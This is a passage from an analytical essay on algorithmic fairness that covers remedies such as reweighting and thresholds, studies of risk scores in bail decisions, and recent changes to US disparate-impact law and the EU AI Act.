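| Judge people only by relevant traits | Permitted, because savings affect repayment | Permitted, because past crime predicts future crime | Permitted, because housing affects treatment |
| Burden people only for what they chose | Wrong, because the applicant did not choose the family's history | Wrong if innocent residents bear the burden | Permitted, because it imposes no burden |
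| Respect people as individual agents | Permitted if the lender considers the applicant's own conduct | Permitted for placing patrols, but not as grounds for searching a particular resident | Permitted if patients can decline |
| Hellman's duty not to compound injustice | A reason against, which other reasons may outweigh | A reason against if the patrols make residents worse off | No objection, because it reduces the earlier harm |
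| Eidelson's concern with patterned inequality | A reason against, unless the loan would probably leave the applicant worse off | Depends on whether the patrols help or harm the neighbourhood overall | A reason in favour if it narrows a racial gap |
| Lazar and Stone's predictive justice | No objection if the model works equally well for disadvantaged applicants | No objection if the forecasts work equally well for disadvantaged areas | No objection if the model works equally well for disadvantaged patients |
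| The counterfactual test of Loi and colleagues | Savings probably pass, so it adds no objection | The crime record fails where injustice explains the crime, which is a reason for caution | Unstable housing fails, which is a further reason to help |
| The defence of accurate prediction | Permitted, because the lender treats equal risks equally | Permitted if the patrols protect victims at a reasonable cost to others | Permitted if the help goes where it does the most good |

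## Remedies and the law

Deciding that a lender or a police force treats people unjustly doesn't settle what it should change. Each remedy acts on one part of a decision system. If a hospital uses spending to identify who is ill, a better label corrects the fault for every patient at once, whereas an appeals office would have to find and correct mistakes one by one. But a better label changes nothing when a model correctly predicts that people without savings will miss more payments.

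| Fault | Remedy that can reach it | What the remedy leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The label measures the wrong thing | A label closer to the target, checked against independent evidence | Real differences in the target |
| The data link group membership, or a pure proxy for it, to the outcome | Reweighted data | The effect of inputs that predict the outcome in their own right |
| Errors or flags fall more heavily on one group | A group constraint in training, or different thresholds | The reasons why the groups differ |
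| The threshold gives too little weight to harm from wrong flags | A higher threshold for everyone | The order in which the model ranks people |
| An accurate score leads to a burden where help would do more good | A changed use of the score | The inequality, unless the help reduces it |
| A person's file is wrong or omits something relevant | An explanation and an appeal | Errors that nobody challenges |
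| The tool doesn't work, or no score could justify the burden | No system at all | The faults of whatever replaces it |

During training, a group constraint requires the program to keep some measure, such as the false positive rate, nearly equal across groups, even if its scores then fit the labels less well. The COMPAS experiments showed that the loss of accuracy can be tiny or large.

Appeals help when an institution has got someone's facts wrong. According to Narayanan, agencies have often used flawed data to accuse people of welfare fraud and given them no chance to appeal. Vendors also sell tools as fully automatic and then, when errors appear, point to small print requiring a human to decide. But suppose an agency that allows appeals wrongly flags 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 80 win. The other 920 remain wrongly flagged, and many of them may be the people least able to cope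 with the forms. An appeal also does little for someone whose low score is correct.

Some tools are not worth repairing, and Narayanan gives the example of hiring software that judges candidates from video interviews. Journalists found that one product, Retorio, gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Vendors advertise that their hiring software has passed bias audits, but a program that picked candidates at random could also pass, since it would select the same share of every group and have the same error rates for each.

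### What reweighting and thresholds change

The example of the invented lender with applicants on two sides of town shows how much reweighting can achieve. In it, 10% of group A and 20% of group B missed payments. The rates differed because fewer people in B had savings, and address had no effect of its own.

Suppose the lender's records cover 400 people from each group, of whom 40 in A and 80 in B missed payments. If group and outcome were unrelated, 60 in each group would have missed them. Reweighting gives each case this weight:

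weight = number expected if group and outcome were unrelated / actual number

Each missed payment in A therefore counts as 60/40 = 1.5 cases and each one in B as 60/80 = 0.75. Each person who paid counts as 0.94 in A and 1.06 in B. The table shows what two simple models would predict, one using only address and the other only savings.

| Applicant | Predicted risk, original data | Predicted risk, reweighted data |
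|---|---|---|
| North side | 12% | 15% |
| South side | 18% | 15% |
| With savings | 5% | 6.6% |
| Without savings | 25% | 23.2% |

Reweighting removes the entire effect of address, which predicted missed payments only by revealing the group. It barely changes the effect of savings, because savings also predict missed payments within each group. The small change is an error, since people without savings still miss payments 25% of the time. Amsterdam reweighted the data for Smart Check, and the bias changed direction in the live pilot.

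A lender can equalize approval rates more directly by changing its thresholds. If it accepts only people with a risk below 20%, it lends to everyone with savings, which is 75% of A and 25% of B. To approve 75% of B too, it could lend to two-thirds of the people in B who have no savings. About 18% of its borrowers in B would then miss payments, compared with 5% in A, and two people with the same risk would get different decisions because of their group. American law expressly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races on hiring tests.

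Neither method gives anyone in group B more savings. Changing the loan itself could do more. Suppose the lender lets borrowers postpone payments after losing a job, and this cuts missed payments among people without savings from 25% to 12%. Everyone now meets the 20% limit. The gap between the groups' rates of missed payments falls from 10 percentage points to 3.5, and an accurate model's predictions would reflect the improvement. The groups would still differ in wealth, which no single lender can do much about. Where a model correctly depicts inequality, *Bias does not equal bias* calls for political action and potentially a ban on the system.

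### Scores and the judges who use them

If a court stops using a risk score, its judges go back to predicting risk themselves. The best-known comparison of judges' decisions with a model's predictions is a study of bail in New York City by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). The records lack outcomes for detained defendants, so the researchers relied on lenient and strict judges seeing similar cases. If a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, the researchers know what happened to the lenient judge's 90. They can let the model choose ten of those to detain, then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 the strict judge released.

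In one simulation, which Narayanan quotes, following the model cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial disparities also fell. "Crime" here mainly meant missing a court date, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The study is good evidence that judges often misjudged that risk, but its results assume that the court follows the model, and real judges can ignore a score.

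Later research found that when Kentucky introduced risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than black defendants, a disparity that an audit of the score alone would miss. Within any one county, the two groups saw similar increases in release, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities. In a hypothetical example, release rises by 20 percentage points in a rural county with 900 white and 100 black defendants, and by 5 points in a city with 500 of each. Across both places, release rises by 14.6 points for white defendants and 7.5 for black defendants, even though each court treated the two groups alike.

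Judges are sometimes right to override a score. Narayanan cites a study by Angelova and colleagues in which 10% of judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently by using information that the tool lacked. The other 90% did no better than the algorithm. Some judges override scores for young defendants because they consider those defendants less to blame, which is a moral reason rather than a different prediction. These findings suggest that a court should measure its judges' overrides before banning them or relying on them as a safeguard.

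Comparing accuracy also doesn't determine how much risk justifies detention. Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so harmful that the researchers concluded no existing tool could identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention. People may be poor at imagining either experience, so the survey can't establish the exact threshold. But a court that detains people at a 30% risk of any rearrest would need a strong response to these findings.

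### Helping people come to court

Courts can respond to the risk that a defendant will miss a court date by helping them attend. In a randomised trial with about 5,700 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, researchers including Alex Chohlas-Wood sent some clients text message reminders before their court dates. Judges issued arrest warrants for missed dates against 12.1% of clients who received no reminders and 9.7% of those who did. A court could also use a risk score to decide who gets a phone call or a lift, so that a false positive would lead to unnecessary help rather than detention.

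Reforms of this kind can fail because staff don't have enough time to carry them out. Chohlas-Wood (2026) argues in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* that these reforms require overworked officials to examine cases more closely and weigh alternatives, and that New York City can't afford to hire enough people to do this.

Spending money on helping more people is sometimes better than spending it on predicting who needs help. Suppose a county has $100,000 for lifts to court at $100 a person, and half of all defendants need one. Without a model, it can offer lifts to 1,000 people chosen at random and reach 500 who need them. If a model costs $40,000, the county can offer only 600 lifts, and about 83% of the people the model selects must need one to reach the same number. Narayanan cites research in which Perdomo reaches a similar conclusion about welfare under certain conditions. Text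 messages are so cheap that a court can send them to everyone.

### Is the algorithm the right thing to judge?

Narayanan argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole institution that makes the decision. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, the county would still have been detaining people for crimes they had not committed, based on scores that were hard to understand or challenge. Someone could object to this without comparing groups.

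On this view, statistical repairs fail for several reasons. The disparity may be a symptom of a broken institution, as when employers who don't know how to choose staff buy software that hides the problem. People may have no way to contest a decision. Or the dispute may be political. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery by cost and efficiency, and white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in the areas it chose. Narayanan holds that no definition of fairness can decide how much of the country's past injustice Amazon should correct, and that the question is one for democratic politics.

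Narayanan would therefore study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the officials, rules, software and appeals together. Officials usually work out what they value by choosing between particular policies, but a predictive model requires someone to state the goal in advance, and engineers can end up making that choice without the authority to do so. According to Narayanan, the move to algorithms in allocating donated organs has prioritised maximising total benefit over other values, with little public debate.

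The essay concedes that pressure from the fairness movement has led companies and governments to correct some systems, and Narayanan doubts that they would have acted without it. It also concedes that it is hard to test whether small repairs delay larger reforms, and that campaigns to reform particular institutions, such as criminal justice, also have a mixed record. Narayanan still endorses the view, from an earlier book with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, that unequal error rates are a useful warning sign, though never a target to meet.

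The hospital programme is the best evidence against calling algorithmic fairness a category error. In the researchers' test, a new label nearly doubled the share of black patients selected, with no change to the hospital's staff, budget or purpose. The label is part of the model and determined who would be offered help, so a model can be unfair even though fairness also depends on the institution using it. Audits of algorithms can expose institutional faults too, because bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of separate human decisions, as Narayanan accepts.

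Narayanan's argument is much stronger for pretrial detention, where people disagree over whether the state may impose the burden at all. Equalizing error rates can't resolve that disagreement. Where people already agree on an institution's purpose, such as giving extra care to the sickest patients, the model's properties can matter a great deal.

The essay also warns that technical language can hide political choices. Barocas predicted in 2017 that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise, and would meet resistance when people saw them that way. Since 2025 the US government has resisted such efforts on similar grounds.

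### American law and the search for a better model

US law forbids disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a trait such as race. In some fields it also restricts disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into statute in 1991.

A claimant must first show that a neutral practice causes a substantial disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business, and a model's accuracy helps support that defence. Even if the defence succeeds, the claimant can win by identifying an alternative that would, in the words of *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), serve the firm's goals "equally well" with less disparate impact.

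The alternatives test has become more important because many different models can be about equally accurate, a situation researchers call model multiplicity. For example, a lender with money for 100 loans might receive 100 applications from each of two groups. One model gives most weight to time in the current job and selects 60 people from group A and 40 from group B. Another gives more weight to a record of paying rent and selects 52 from group A and 48 from group B. With either model, 90 borrowers repay, but the second raises group B's approval rate from 67% of group A's to 92%.

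*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and Kim, 2024) argues that for almost any model, there is another that is equally accurate and less discriminatory. It concludes that firms should have to look for one, because it makes little sense to call a model necessary if reasonable effort would have found a better alternative.

This is a sensible duty, but it may achieve little where one input explains a real difference. If the lender whose applicants differed only in savings narrowed the gap while approving the same number of people, it would have to replace some applicants who had savings with others who had none, and more borrowers would miss payments. It is also hard to tell whether two models are equally accurate. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 test cases will typically be off by about one percentage point by chance.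 A firm that trains a hundred models and picks the one with the smallest gap should check that model on new data, because its gap is probably small partly by luck.

Sceptics also object that such a search could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that a firm keep training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity is large enough to justify the effort. Suppose equally accurate models have disparities spread evenly between 6 and 14 percentage points, and the best one so far has a disparity of 8. The next model has a 25% chance of doing better, by 1 point on average, so the expected gain is 0.25 points. If the firm stops when the expected gain falls below 0.1 points, it will stop once it finds a model with a disparity of about 7.3 or less. Real firms don't know the spread in advance, so the paper develops statistical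 tools for estimating the gain from further searching, but someone still has to decide how large a gain justifies the effort.

### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" as far as possible, according to McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025). The order also directed agencies to give such cases low priority, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability From Title VI*. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the order's effect varies by field.

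The effect is greatest on institutions that receive federal money, including many police forces, hospitals and welfare agencies. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids them to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, effective 10 December 2025, and the Department of Transportation later did the same. The Education Department dropped its own standard in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce these regulations, so a patient or benefit claimant can't enforce them once an agency abandons them.

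In housing, people can still bring disparate-impact claims, which the Supreme Court accepted under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed deleting its rules on how to prove and defend against such claims. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026), HUD does not call the claims invalid and would leave the legal test to the courts.

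The law on lending is less certain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2026), changed its credit regulation effective 21 July 2026. It removed an "effects test" that had been there since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The bureau now maintains that the credit statute doesn't cover disparate impact, but it is unclear whether courts will agree, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed the second lawsuit against the rule on 29 October.

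Employees keep their right to sue because it is in the statute, but employers are losing the official guidance on how to comply. In October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In December, it approved a final rule rescinding its decades-old guidelines on hiring procedures (SHRM, 2026, *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines*), which contained the four-fifths rule.

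*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency said such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies base decisions on race. The second reason is a serious objection to separate thresholds for each race. It is weaker against a lender that switches from job tenure to rent payments, because every applicant then faces the same rule. But the lender has chosen that rule partly for its racial effect, and American courts have not settled when this is lawful.

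States can enforce their own laws whatever federal agencies do. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general stated in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Some states have also legislated on algorithms, so a job applicant's protection increasingly depends on where they live. An Illinois amendment that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group, and from using zip codes as a proxy for such a group.

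### European law and the AI Act

European Union law treats a neutral practice as indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the institution using it can justify it. To do so, the institution must show that the practice serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. Accurate predictions can help show that a practice is appropriate, but they don't prove that it is necessary.

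In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Bulgarian electricity company that had put meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where residents could hardly read them, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said that people in the district often tampered with meters. The court held that even if this was true, the national court had to ask whether another method would prevent tampering and whether the harm to residents was disproportionate. It also said that the practice might be direct discrimination, which is harder to justify. A welfare agency that singled out a district because accurate records showed more fraud there could face similar questions.

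Accuracy is an even weaker defence when a system uses the protected attribute itself. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices when statistics supported the difference.

The EU's AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*) mainly regulates how institutions build and supervise systems. It classifies many uses in employment, education, credit, welfare and law enforcement as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public authorities must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, as must anyone who uses one to assess creditworthiness or set certain insurance prices. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so discrimination law still determines whether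 an accurate model's unequal effects are justified.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, about a week before they were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Act's ban on some predictive policing already applies.

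The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes it easier to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems already had a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this to the institutions that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. According to its preamble, such biases can prevent people from getting public services. An agency that withholds ethnicity from its model could use this legal basis to test whether the remaining inputs reveal it, but it would first need ethnicity data.
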